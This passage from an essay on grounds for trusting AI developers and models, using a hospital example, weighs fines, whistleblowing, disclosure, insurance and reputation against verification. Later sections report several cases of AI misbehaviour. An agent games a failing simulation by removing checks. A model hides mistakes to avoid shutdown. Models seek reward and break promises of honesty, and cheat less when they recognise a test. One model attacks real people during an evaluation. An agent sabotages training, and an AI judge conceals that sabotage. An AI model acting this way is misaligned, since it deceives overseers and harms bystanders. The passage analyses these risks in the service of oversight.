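| SB 53, one violation | Up to $1 million | 8 minutes |
| SB 53, a hundred violations | Up to $100 million | 13 hours |
| EU AI Act, based on 2026 revenue | Up to about $1.5 billion | 8 days |
| Copyright settlement | $1.5 billion | 8 days |

A one-in-ten chance of the largest European fine has an expected cost of $150 million. A developer could hire many testers for that amount, but delaying a release to test it might cost more. If two months of extra testing reduced Anthropic's sales over that period by 5%, it would lose over $500 million.

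However, if a rule requires every developer to test for two months, for example, a careful developer also loses far fewer customers to faster rivals while it tests. Askell and colleagues thought that regulation of this kind helps explain why drug companies don't race each other to the bottom on safety. Reducing the disadvantage of testing may do more for safety than the fine does, but only if the regulator can check that developers tested for the full two months.

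### Whistleblowers

Protecting whistleblowers mainly raises q and p. Suppose 20 employees know that the company skipped a test. If each has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one will is 64%. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 1%, it falls to 18%. (In practice colleagues talk to each other, so their decisions aren't independent.)

SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Developers also can't use contracts to prevent such reports. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with directors every quarter, except that a director accused in a report must not be shown it. If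 an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

These protections are strong, but they cover only the small group of employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another role who happens to find a forged test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to the Assembly's analysis. The EU's whistleblower rules, which have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, also protect contractors, former staff and job applicants.

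SB 53 also offers no reward for a report, and money seems to matter. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the cases, against 14% in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap is large. Staff at AI companies can now earn a similar reward in one situation, when they report that their company lied to its investors. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects if their information leads to penalties above $1 million.

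### What a company tells investors

Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, it made its safety promises mainly in blog posts and policies on its website. Such promises are hard to sue over when they are broken. An investor who lost money because of a false blog post would normally have to show that the company knew the post was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A hospital that read the same post might have no claim unless the promise was in its contract.

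A company files a registration statement before selling shares. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, buyers of those shares can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in it without showing that the company knew. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they can show that they investigated properly. Total damages can't exceed what investors paid in the offering. Investors paid $81.3 billion in Anthropic's offering, CBS News reported, which is more than a year of the company's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

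Anthropic's filings show how this liability can affect what a company discloses. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the passage about this threshold. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a big acceleration until afterwards. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, admitted that this had already happened and added that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors it had determined that the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models, and deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

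Zinner found no separate announcement of this in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company may not have meant to keep quiet, since it had written the day before that it planned to publish more on the subject soon. But it was about to sell shares, and leaving an outdated sentence in the filing would have exposed it to lawsuits. It then filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November, the day before it set its share price, while a blog post had no comparable deadline.

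Securities law required Anthropic to disclose that it had met the threshold, but not to act on it. The company told investors that it was "evaluating the implications". It didn't name the future models it had in mind or say how much acceleration it expected from them. The SEC doesn't vouch for any of these statements, according to the standard notice on the filing's cover.

Investors can sue a company over a danger its prospectus left out, but hardly ever over one it exaggerated, so its lawyers have good reason to include everything. Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, against 15,600 for Meta when it went public (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). They warn that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A writer at The State of AI argues that Anthropic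 risked little by such candour when it helped to sell the brand, but that it means more in a prospectus, where the company is legally liable for it. This seems only half right, given how rarely a company is sued for overstating a danger. The hospital would learn more from a company's definite statements about its present situation, because those are the ones it can get into trouble for.

This part of the law also protects only investors. A developer that truthfully told them it had cut its safety testing to release faster would not have broken it, and the woman in the distant town could not sue under it.

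### When the harm is bigger than the company

Courts can't collect more than a company has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. It imposes an expected loss of $10 billion a year on the world, but at worst it goes bankrupt, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion. If a safeguard costing $5 billion a year would remove the danger, society would be better off with it, but the developer would be spending $5 billion to save at most $1 billion. A bigger fine doesn't help, because the company can't pay that either. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Steven Shavell, 1986) analyses this problem.

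Compulsory insurance can narrow the gap between the harm a developer risks causing and the losses it bears. Suppose the law requires the developer to carry $200 billion of cover. An insurer that knows the risk will charge at least 1% of that, or $2 billion a year. Together with the $1 billion in expected losses it already faced, the developer now bears $3 billion of the $10 billion in expected annual harm. A safeguard that cuts the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.1% would now save it $2.7 billion a year instead of $0.9 billion, so it would pay $2 billion a year for one. It still wouldn't pay $5 billion, although the safeguard would prevent $9 billion a year in expected harm.

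The insurance has to be compulsory because a company gains little by insuring against losses that would fall on other people after it went bankrupt. The insurer also has to be able to check whether the safeguard is in place. Otherwise it charges $2 billion either way, and the developer loses most of its reason to install the safeguard. Insurance could even make developers less careful, because an accident costing $50 billion would wipe out half of an uninsured developer's value but might cost an insured one nothing. Insurers deal with this kind of moral hazard by leaving part of each loss with the customer and by inspecting what they insure. AI Frontiers' case for compulsory insurance depends on insurers doing this well.

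To close the gap, the developer would need $900 billion of cover. Reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, held a little over $700 billion of capital worldwide in 2025, and they need it to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave investors a similar warning about capacity and said insurers might also lack the expertise. Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover even the copyright settlement, which was less than $2 billion.

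The American nuclear industry partly corrects its operators' incentives by making them share liability. Each reactor must have $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor pay up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Their total liability is capped at the combined amount, about $16 billion. This shared liability gives each operator a reason to care how safely the others run their plants, and may be part of why the industry's inspection body has worked fairly well. A similar pool would give AI developers a reason to report a careless rival, though with so few members its funds would be small compared with the damage from the worst disasters.

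### What insurers will cover

For now, many insurers are moving away from covering AI. *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026) reports that standard forms for removing generative AI from general liability policies have been available since January. By August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports, there were 2,369 records of such exclusions in force and no "admitted" product, meaning one sold by a state-licensed insurer, to replace the cover. The head of Marsh, an insurance broker, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over what the exclusions cover. If a doctor acts on a wrong summary, for example, it may be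 unclear whether the injury arose out of AI or out of the doctor's failure to read the notes. The hospital should find out what its policies exclude before it connects the model.

Some specialists do sell cover for AI failures. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI products since 2018, and Armilla began selling policies against AI errors with the backing of Lloyd's underwriters in 2025. These policies suit a business whose chatbot might give a customer bad advice. The cover available to developers is small compared with the damage their systems could cause. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower.

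Insurance exclusions can help safety in one way. A developer that can't insure against an accident has to pay for it itself, so it keeps its full incentive to prevent any accident it could afford to pay for. But victims of a larger accident may go unpaid, and no insurer with money at risk inspects the developer's safeguards beforehand.

Anthropic is in a better position than the company in the example, at least on paper. Its share sale valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), so its shareholders could lose more than $1 trillion. This helps with deterrence more than with compensation. Most of that value rests on hopes of future profits and would vanish after a catastrophe, and victims might have to share what was left with suppliers, to which Anthropic has committed about $895 billion. The damage could also be far greater than $1 trillion.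 The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States alone at about $16 trillion. If a model helped somebody make a comparable pathogen, even a company of Anthropic's size would lose less than a tenth of the damage. After an existential catastrophe, there would be nobody left to sue or compensate.

For harms on this scale, the only useful controls are those that act before the harm occurs, such as an inspector with the power to stop a release.

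### Does control replace trust?

Control might also backfire, because people sometimes do less for those who control them. Falk and Kosfeld found this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). They paired students in Zurich anonymously for a single round. One student, the agent, got 120 points and could give any number of them to the other, the principal, who received two points for each point given. The principal could leave the agent free or impose a minimum gift of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the group. Agents decided in advance what they would give in either case.

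Agents gave less on average when principals imposed a minimum than when principals left them free. With a minimum of 5 points, free agents gave 25.1 points and controlled agents gave 12.2. With a minimum of 10, the figures were 23.0 and 17.5, and with a minimum of 20 they were almost the same, at 26.7 and 25.4. Many agents took control as a sign of distrust. A purely selfish agent gives nothing when free and the minimum when controlled, so principals facing such agents should always impose the minimum. But about 70% or more of principals left the agent free when the minimum was 5 or 10, so most of them seem to have expected agents to respond to control by giving less.

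Later evidence is less striking. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the versions with the two lower minimums on 476 people from several places. Some agents again gave less when controlled, but usually too few to make control unprofitable.

The result probably doesn't extend fully to companies. The agents were spending their own money and reacting to a personal slight. A company's directors answer to shareholders, who would not want them to weaken a safeguard out of resentment toward a regulator. Falk and Kosfeld also found that agents gave more when the experimenters imposed the minimum than when the principal chose it. A law that applies to every developer is more like the experimenters' rule, since it doesn't single anyone out. In Gujarat, stricter auditing made plants pollute less, with no sign of a backlash.

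But much of the best safety work is voluntary. No regulation requires a researcher to spend a weekend following up a strange test result. If the company's lawyers take over and everyone starts working to a checklist, this kind of effort may decline. Some evidence for this comes from Australian nursing homes, where Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite found in *Trust and Compliance* (1994) that compliance improved more when managers felt inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. But the inspectors may simply have trusted the managers who were going to improve anyway.

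The danger is greatest when the control is weak, because the penalty may not make up for the concern it displaces. Suppose a developer will keep safeguards that cost up to 5.9, of which 0.9 comes from protecting its future business and 5 from its concern for strangers. If a small fine adds 0.1 but halves that concern, the limit drops to 3.5, and the developer would no longer keep a safeguard that costs 5. A fine that adds 5 would leave the limit at 5.9 even if all the concern disappeared. Something like the first case happened when Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had Israeli day-care centres fine parents for collecting their children late (*A Fine Is a Price*, 2000). Late pick-ups roughly doubled, apparently because parents now felt they were paying for the extra time. Developers could likewise come to treat a maximum fine of $1 million per violation as a price.

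Strong controls can also make trust easier to justify, because they protect a well-meaning developer from rivals with worse intentions. If a law bound every developer, a sincere one could adopt the strict measures that Anthropic says it can't commit to alone. The hospital would still have to trust the developer on some things, including what it puts in the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to follow.

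## Do these accounts apply to an AI system itself?

Once the hospital connects the model to its patient records, its doctors will use the model every day and may never think about the company. They will probably say they trust the model, or say they don't. The European Commission's expert group on AI used the same language in its 2019 guidelines for "trustworthy AI". Some philosophers think this language is a mistake, and that the doctors can trust only the people and companies behind the model.

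### Can anyone trust a machine?

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people can rely on AI but can't trust it. AI meets some of the usual conditions for trust, since users can have confidence in a system, think it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But on most accounts, the trusted party must also be capable of betrayal and must act out of good will or because of a commitment. Ryan argues that AI systems don't meet these conditions because they feel nothing towards their users and can't bear moral responsibility. Only the account that treats trust as a prediction fits AI, and Ryan thinks that account describes reliance rather than trust.

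Ryan thinks a machine can disappoint its users but not betray them, and borrows an example from another philosopher, Tavani. Tavani imagines owning a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur that refuses his order to drive through a red light when he needs to get his wife to hospital. He would feel let down, but admits it would be unfair to call this betrayal, because the robot's software left it no other choice.

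Ryan also worries that calling AI trustworthy moves responsibility away from companies. People who buy on eBay rely on its algorithms, but they trust the company to protect them from fraud. If the algorithms harm them, the company has let them down by failing to prevent the harm. Similarly, if the model invents a drug allergy, the hospital may have a complaint against the developer, and perhaps against its own managers for not checking, but it would be pointless to resent the model.

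*In AI We Trust Incrementally* (Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, 2019) defends a less demanding notion of trust that applies to machines as well as people. "Simple trust" is the willingness to rely on something without checking it further, and "reflective trust" adds the belief that it deserves such reliance. A data scientist who has designed and tested a system can have both. A doctor who stops comparing a system's summaries with the original notes just because she is tired of doing so has only simple trust.

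Most people step into a lift without inspecting it, but it is not obvious that this failure to check turns their reliance into trust. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) raise this doubt in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, and offer a different defence against critics such as Thomas Metzinger, a member of the Commission's own expert group, who called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". They argue that trust in AI and trust in people are separate notions with a common core. In both cases somebody is vulnerable, needs the other party to be reliable, and needs something more than reliability. The extra element is motives or obligations in the case of people, and features such as fairness, transparency and human oversight in the case of AI. Some systems for detecting skin cancer, for example, do as well as doctors in tests but lack fairness because they do significantly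 worse on dark skin.

This defence makes sense of the phrase, but the developer controls most of the extra features, including whose skin appears in the training pictures. The hospital therefore ends up questioning the developer whichever side is right. Ryan's argument also covers only systems built for specific tasks, and the hospital's model is much more general. The hospital doesn't need to settle the proper use of the word "trust", but it will be giving the model some discretion, such as over what to leave out of a summary, and it needs grounds for doing so.

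### A friend or a service?

The way a model talks can mislead people about their grounds for trusting it. In *AI and Trust* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier distinguishes interpersonal trust from social trust. If you ask a friend to take a package across town, you rely on your friend's morals and reputation. If you pay the post office, you rely mainly on laws and technology that make strangers behave predictably. Social trust lets millions of people who have never met deal with one another.

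Schneier expects people to treat AI systems as friends when they are services run by companies. People already make this mistake with brands, and a model that converses fluently and remembers their worries makes it much easier. He warns that such systems could be "double agents" that appear to work for the user but also work for their owner. A chatbot might recommend a hotel because it is the best deal or because the hotel pays the chatbot's owner a commission, and its reply would look the same to the user in both cases.

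OpenAI's decision to put adverts in its chatbot makes this less hypothetical, although an advert that users can see is not a hidden bribe. Schneier probably goes too far when he assumes companies are as immoral as the law and their reputations allow, since some have given up money for their principles. But his warning doesn't depend on the company being bad. A colleague who admits a mistake risks some embarrassment, so her admission is some evidence about her character. A model's apology carries no such risk, and its polite manner is a design choice. The doctors should not treat its friendliness as evidence that it is careful.

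### Who pays for the model's mistakes?

A clerk deciding whether to hide an error in a patient's notes knows she may lose her job for it. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that an AI system faces nothing equivalent. Engineers can retrain it, restrict it or switch it off, but it has no career to protect, and the serious consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. He calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry".

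DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of an AI agent (a system that acts through software tools) assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could make the simulation finish by loosening the numerical tolerances or by removing the check that revealed the problem. Either would complete the task while hiding evidence that the scientists need. A human scientist would know that she might later suffer for taking this shortcut. The agent might predict that the shortcut will hide a fault and take it anyway, because it would not suffer the consequences.

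One reply is that we don't hold autopilots or medical devices accountable either. We hold their makers and users responsible, and that works reasonably well. DeBardeleben partly agrees and doesn't want to shift blame to the model, but he argues that the threat of a lawsuit can affect what the model does only through what the organisation does beforehand. A hospital's fear of being sued over a wrong prescription protects patients only if it leads the hospital to, for example, stop the model from changing prescriptions without a pharmacist's approval.

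DeBardeleben thinks OpenAI was to blame for the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, although no human directed each step of the attack and some people described OpenAI's models as having gone rogue. OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced attacks as part of a test, weakened its tendency to refuse, and relied on a barrier that failed. The system was still pursuing the goal it had been given. A better-behaved model might have stopped at the limits of the test, so the model's training was also at fault, but OpenAI was responsible for that too.

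### Could a model learn to fear consequences?

Future AI systems might care about staying in operation or keeping a good reputation, in which case penalties could deter them much as they deter people. DeBardeleben accepts that this is possible in principle, but replies that most current systems have no lasting concern for themselves and that giving them one could make them more dangerous, because they might resist being switched off or conceal their defects.

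Suppose a hospital uses a model that values its continued operation at 100, and the model discovers that it has made a serious mistake. If it reports the mistake, there is a 20% chance that the hospital will switch it off, an expected loss of 20. If it hides the mistake, there is a 5% chance that the hospital will find out and switch it off, an expected loss of 5, so the model does better by hiding it. The hospital could change this by never punishing an honest report, but then the threat of punishment would deter fewer mistakes. Companies face a similar choice about whether to publish their own failures, and building a model that values its continued operation would create the same problem in the model.

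Current models may already respond to something like an incentive, which comes from their training rather than from fear of being switched off. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model might learn to do what its developer wants, or it might learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, the two kinds of model can behave identically.

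To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their graders. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other's implied the opposite. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

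A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, but only 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version often explicitly stated its choice in its written reasoning. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose on average during training, though the trend was stronger in some tests than others.

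These were not the versions OpenAI sold, and safety training might have reduced the effect. Still, the result complicates the claim that incentives don't affect the model. The threat of dismissal doesn't deter it, but its predictions about what a grader will reward can strongly affect its behavior.

A model's pursuit of reward is a poor ground for trust, for the same reason that the sexist employer was a problem for Hardin's account. The employer looked after his employees' interests only as far as it suited him. A reward-seeking model might be careful about drug doses if it believed that a grader was checking them, and careless about everything else. The hospital would have to know which graders the model believes are checking its work, and whether they reward the right things. The developer designs the graders used in training, so the hospital would again depend on the developer's judgement.

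### What does a model's track record show?

A model's record is harder for the hospital to use than a clerk's ten years of good work, because the model may be different tomorrow. Ferrario and colleagues note that some systems keep retraining on new data, so the same patient could get a different result depending on the day. They think a program that learns is arguably less trustworthy than one that doesn't, unless somebody controls the learning well. Other models stay fixed until the developer replaces them, which now often happens within months. The hospital should record which version produced each summary, and shouldn't assume that a new version will be as reliable as the old one.

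One advantage the model has over the clerk is that thousands of copies can build up a record at once. Suppose 500 hospitals each check ten random summaries a day. If they pool their results and find no serious errors, they can be 95% confident after one day that the model makes serious errors in fewer than about one in 1,700 summaries. A new clerk would take years to provide that much evidence.

But copies also share their faults. If an unusual abbreviation makes one copy leave out an allergy, it will probably make the others leave it out too, while 500 clerks would be unlikely to make the same mistake on the same morning. A hospital also can't assume that the model will answer the same way twice. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists stability as a property to check separately from correctness, and suggests that researchers have paid less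 attention to it. And the hospitals will learn almost nothing about whether the model would help a stranger make a pathogen, however many summaries they check.

Records become even harder to interpret when agents rely on other agents. V and colleagues describe a software project in which six agents plan, specify, design, write, review and test a program. The person in charge may approve the design without reading every line, and then depend on it in everything later agents build. If each of the six agents has a 95% chance of doing its part correctly, and nobody catches the mistakes, the final program has only a 74% chance of being right. The last agent could have an excellent record and still pass on an error from the first.

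### How could AI agents trust each other?

An agent that buys supplies for the hospital might deal with a seller's agent that it has never met. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (2025), a comparison that *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) cites, sorts the possible grounds for trust between AI agents into six kinds. They are close relatives of the grounds for trusting a company:

| Ground | What the seller's agent might offer the hospital's agent |
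|---|---|
| Brief | A credential that others can check, such as a certificate from a licensed wholesaler |
| Claim | Its own description of who it is and what it can do |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence, for example that it is running a particular program |
| Stake | A deposit that it forfeits if it cheats |
| Reputation | Feedback from earlier customers |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what it can do, such as a ban on charging more than the agreed price |

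The comparison concludes that no single ground for trust is enough, and that proofs and stakes should protect the most consequential actions. This seems sensible, because claims and reputation are easy to fake. One person can run a thousand agents that praise each other, and can abandon an agent with a bad reputation and register a new one.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should tie together its operator, software version, permitted tasks and evidence of its past behaviour. Public registries for AI agents have started to collect such information but have little of it so far. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* cites a 2026 study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, who found that many agents had joined one such registry but only a small subset had much supporting evidence.

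A stake is a deposit that is lost if an agent is caught cheating, and it works like the bond that made a developer's pledge believable. If the agent could gain 50 by cheating and has an even chance of being caught, the deposit must be more than 100 to make cheating unprofitable on average. But the agent's owner loses the deposit, and the loss may not matter to the agent. The stake gives the owner a reason to build an honest agent, so it is another incentive for a company or person.

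### Alignment as shared goals

The closest counterpart to shared goals is alignment, the attempt to make an AI system pursue the goals people intend it to have. If alignment succeeds, a model will behave well even when nobody is checking. Similarly, in the earlier formula, a developer's concern for strangers protected a safeguard regardless of the chance that its absence would be discovered.

But the hospital has to ask whose goals the model shares. A model that did exactly what its developer wanted could still be Schneier's double agent and steer the hospital towards the developer's more expensive products. If it did what each user wanted instead, it would help a user who wanted to attack a water supply, so the woman in the distant town needs it to share some of her goals even though she has never used it.

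To trust a model because its developer has the right goals, the hospital also has to believe that training gave the model the goals its developer intended. This adds a fifth premise to the four in its case for trusting the developer's goals. With 80% confidence in each of those four, the hospital was only 41% confident in them all. If it is also 80% confident in the fifth, its overall confidence falls to 33%.

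Evidence about a model's goals can be better than evidence about a person's because researchers can give copies of the same model opposite beliefs about what will be rewarded and compare how they behave. Højmark and colleagues did almost exactly this with o3. Nobody can do the same with a chief executive to see which promises depend on what investors will reward. If developers let outsiders use this method, it could show how far a model's good behaviour depends on what it thinks its graders want.

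A well-aligned model may still be too dangerous to release without limits. DeBardeleben gives the example of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. Anthropic reported little misaligned behaviour but warned that the models' hacking abilities could do serious damage without safeguards, so it offered the less restricted Mythos only to approved users. The US government then temporarily barred foreign nationals from using either model. Neither the company nor the government thought good alignment test results were enough to justify unrestricted release.

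### What if the model knows it is being tested?

Unlike a chimney or an account book, an AI system may recognise that it is being tested, which is a problem for verification. Suspicion alone doesn't make the results wrong, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. cheema (2026) makes this distinction in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and looks at Anthropic's own figures. In 43% of the company's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, readings from inside the model suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

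A small experiment suggests that the change can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, a task with a tempting shortcut, which it took in 34% of attempts. When the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark, the figure fell to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The experiment covered a single task and took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if Fable 5.2 behaved this way generally, an auditor whose tests were easy to recognise would see only about a fifth of the cheating.

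Something similar happened with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. Engineers had written that software on purpose, so the company had clearly lied, and investigators could find the code. A model might learn to behave differently in tests without its developer intending it. The developer could then report the test results honestly and still mislead the hospital.

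Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during an evaluation of hacking ability by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated parts of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that evaluators take bad behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

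Evidence from real use avoids part of this problem, because nobody has to invent a convincing test. One common method is to have a second AI agent read the first agent's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns, based on tests before release, that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. The second agent also may not be independent. DeBardeleben describes an Anthropic simulation in which an AI agent sabotaged a training run that it objected to. An AI judge reviewed the record but declined to report the sabotage because it shared the objection.

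### What the system borrows from its developer

The hospital can establish some facts about the model without trusting the developer. Doctors can compare a random sample of summaries with the original notes and count the errors themselves. This is the strongest evidence the hospital will get of how well the model does the job it bought it for.

Most of the hospital's other reasons for confidence come from the developer. The hospital relies on the developer to say when the model changes, to disclose any hidden instructions that favour the developer's products, and to report what its testers found. It also depends on the developer's choice of graders and goals, and on the developer to fix the model after a failure. Ferrario and colleagues suggest that an ordinary user's belief in an AI system may rest on the company's brand reputation. Reputation is a reasonable way to judge things the user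 can't check, as long as the company has earned it for those things in particular. The woman in the distant town can't check any summaries, so nearly all her reasons for confidence have to come from the developer and the people who oversee it.

But even an honest developer can't pass on knowledge it doesn't have. Suppose the hospital is 95% confident that the developer honestly reports what it believes about the model, and 80% confident that those beliefs are correct. It should then be about 76% confident that an assurance from the developer is both honest and correct. A thorough investigation of the company might raise the 95% to nearly 100%, but the hospital's confidence in the assurance still couldn't rise above 80%. To raise it further, somebody has to learn more about the model itself.

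The hospital can also limit what the model does. If the model can only draft summaries, and a doctor checks every draft against the notes, the hospital can use it safely without much confidence in the model or the company. But the hospital needs good reasons to be confident in both if the model can change prescriptions on its own.

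## How much checking should go with trust?

If a doctor compares every draft with the patient's notes, the hospital loses much of the time the model was meant to save, but if nobody checks the drafts, it won't notice when the model gets worse. The hospital can also rely on what others say about the developer, or on an outside audit. The right mix depends mostly on what kind of failure worries the hospital.

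### Verification or reputation?

Reputation works best when failures are frequent, visible and easy to fix. In May 2024 Google added short AI answers to its search engine, and one of them suggested putting glue in pizza sauce to make the cheese stick. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes how the story spread through social media and then newspapers, and how Google improved the feature. An audit would have cost more and might well have missed the fault, since few auditors would think to test questions about pizza. Users also keep finding faults long after an audit ends.

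A good reputation is weak evidence that a developer guards against rare failures. Suppose a careless developer has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careful one has a 0.2% chance. If the hospital starts out thinking its supplier is equally likely to be either kind, then after ten years without a catastrophe it should be only about 55% confident that the supplier is careful. An auditor can instead check the supplier's precautions against catastrophes, or attack the model until something goes wrong.

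Verification also works better than reputation for hidden failures, because a developer that hides its failures has the same clean record as one that has none. The companies that lost so much over false accounts did so only after somebody exposed them. When a failure is irreversible, as with a pathogen, reputation works too late, so somebody has to check before release.

But reputation and verification depend on each other. A reputation is worth little unless somebody has checked the facts behind it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes how the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru exposed hidden bias in companies' face-analysis systems by testing them on a diverse set of faces. Microsoft and others then reported improving their systems. The public registries where AI agents rate one another have had much less checking. Xiong and colleagues, cited in *AgentValve* (2026), found that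 more than 98% of the feedback in registries on three blockchains has neither proof of payment nor a link to any task.

Most people have to rely on the reputation of whoever does the verification. The hospital can't repeat METR's interviews at Anthropic, so it has to judge METR by its past reports and its independence. The hospital's patients probably haven't heard of METR, so they have to judge the hospital instead.

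*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) builds this mutual dependence into a system in which AI agents report each other's misconduct. Each agent starts with a reputation of 2/3 for accurate reporting, which is just enough for one report to trigger a check. If the check shows the report was false, the agent's reputation falls to 1/2, and its next report triggers a check only if a second report supports it. A regulator with few auditors could treat complaints about developers in much the same way.

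Reputation can replace some checking, but perhaps not much. *AME* (2026) simulated 100 contributors to a market for generative AI, with a 10% random audit rate. Adding a reputation system improved honesty about as much as raising the audit rate to 14% would have.

### A game of trusting and checking

*Trust or Check?*, by Adeela Bashir and colleagues, uses a repeated game to study how much users should check on AI developers. In the game, trusting a developer means monitoring it less. This definition builds on earlier work, including *Disentangling trust from cooperation* by Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), who wanted a measure of trust that works for both people and machines. To measure trust this way, an observer only has to see how often one party spends resources checking on the other.

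In the game, a user and a developer interact over several rounds. The developer is either always safe, which costs it something every round, or always unsafe, which brings a penalty in any round when somebody uses its product. The user follows one of five strategies. The first two are to always use the product or never use it, without checking. In the third, the user checks every round and stops using the product after a failure. The fourth is the same until the user has seen several safe rounds in a row, after which it checks only occasionally. In the fifth, the user checks less after several unsafe rounds in a row, because it has given up on the developer.

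Suppose the game lasts ten rounds. The developer gains 4 in each round that somebody uses its product, safety lowers its payoff by 1, and the penalty is 0.5. The user gains 4 per round from a safe product and loses 0.8 per round from an unsafe one, and each check lowers the user's payoff by 0.1. After three rounds, the occasional checkers reduce their checking to a quarter of the time. The table shows the average payoffs per round.

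| User's strategy | User, with a safe developer | User, with an unsafe developer | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use | 4 | −0.8 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Never use | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Check every round | 3.9 | −0.18 | 3 | 0.35 |
| Check less after safe rounds | 3.95 | −0.18 | 3 | 0.35 |
| Check less after unsafe rounds | 3.9 | −0.13 | 3 | 0.35 |

If everybody uses the product and nobody checks, an unsafe developer earns 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 per round and a safe one earns 4 − 1 = 3, so it pays to be unsafe. If everybody checks every round, an unsafe developer earns 3.5 in the first round and nothing in the other nine, which averages 0.35. If a share m of users check and the rest never do, it earns

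3.5(1 − m) + 0.35m = 3.5 − 3.15m.

This is less than 3 when m is more than 0.5/3.15, or about 16%. So if roughly one user in six checks, developers have reason to be safe, and the other five benefit without checking.

### Why people stop checking

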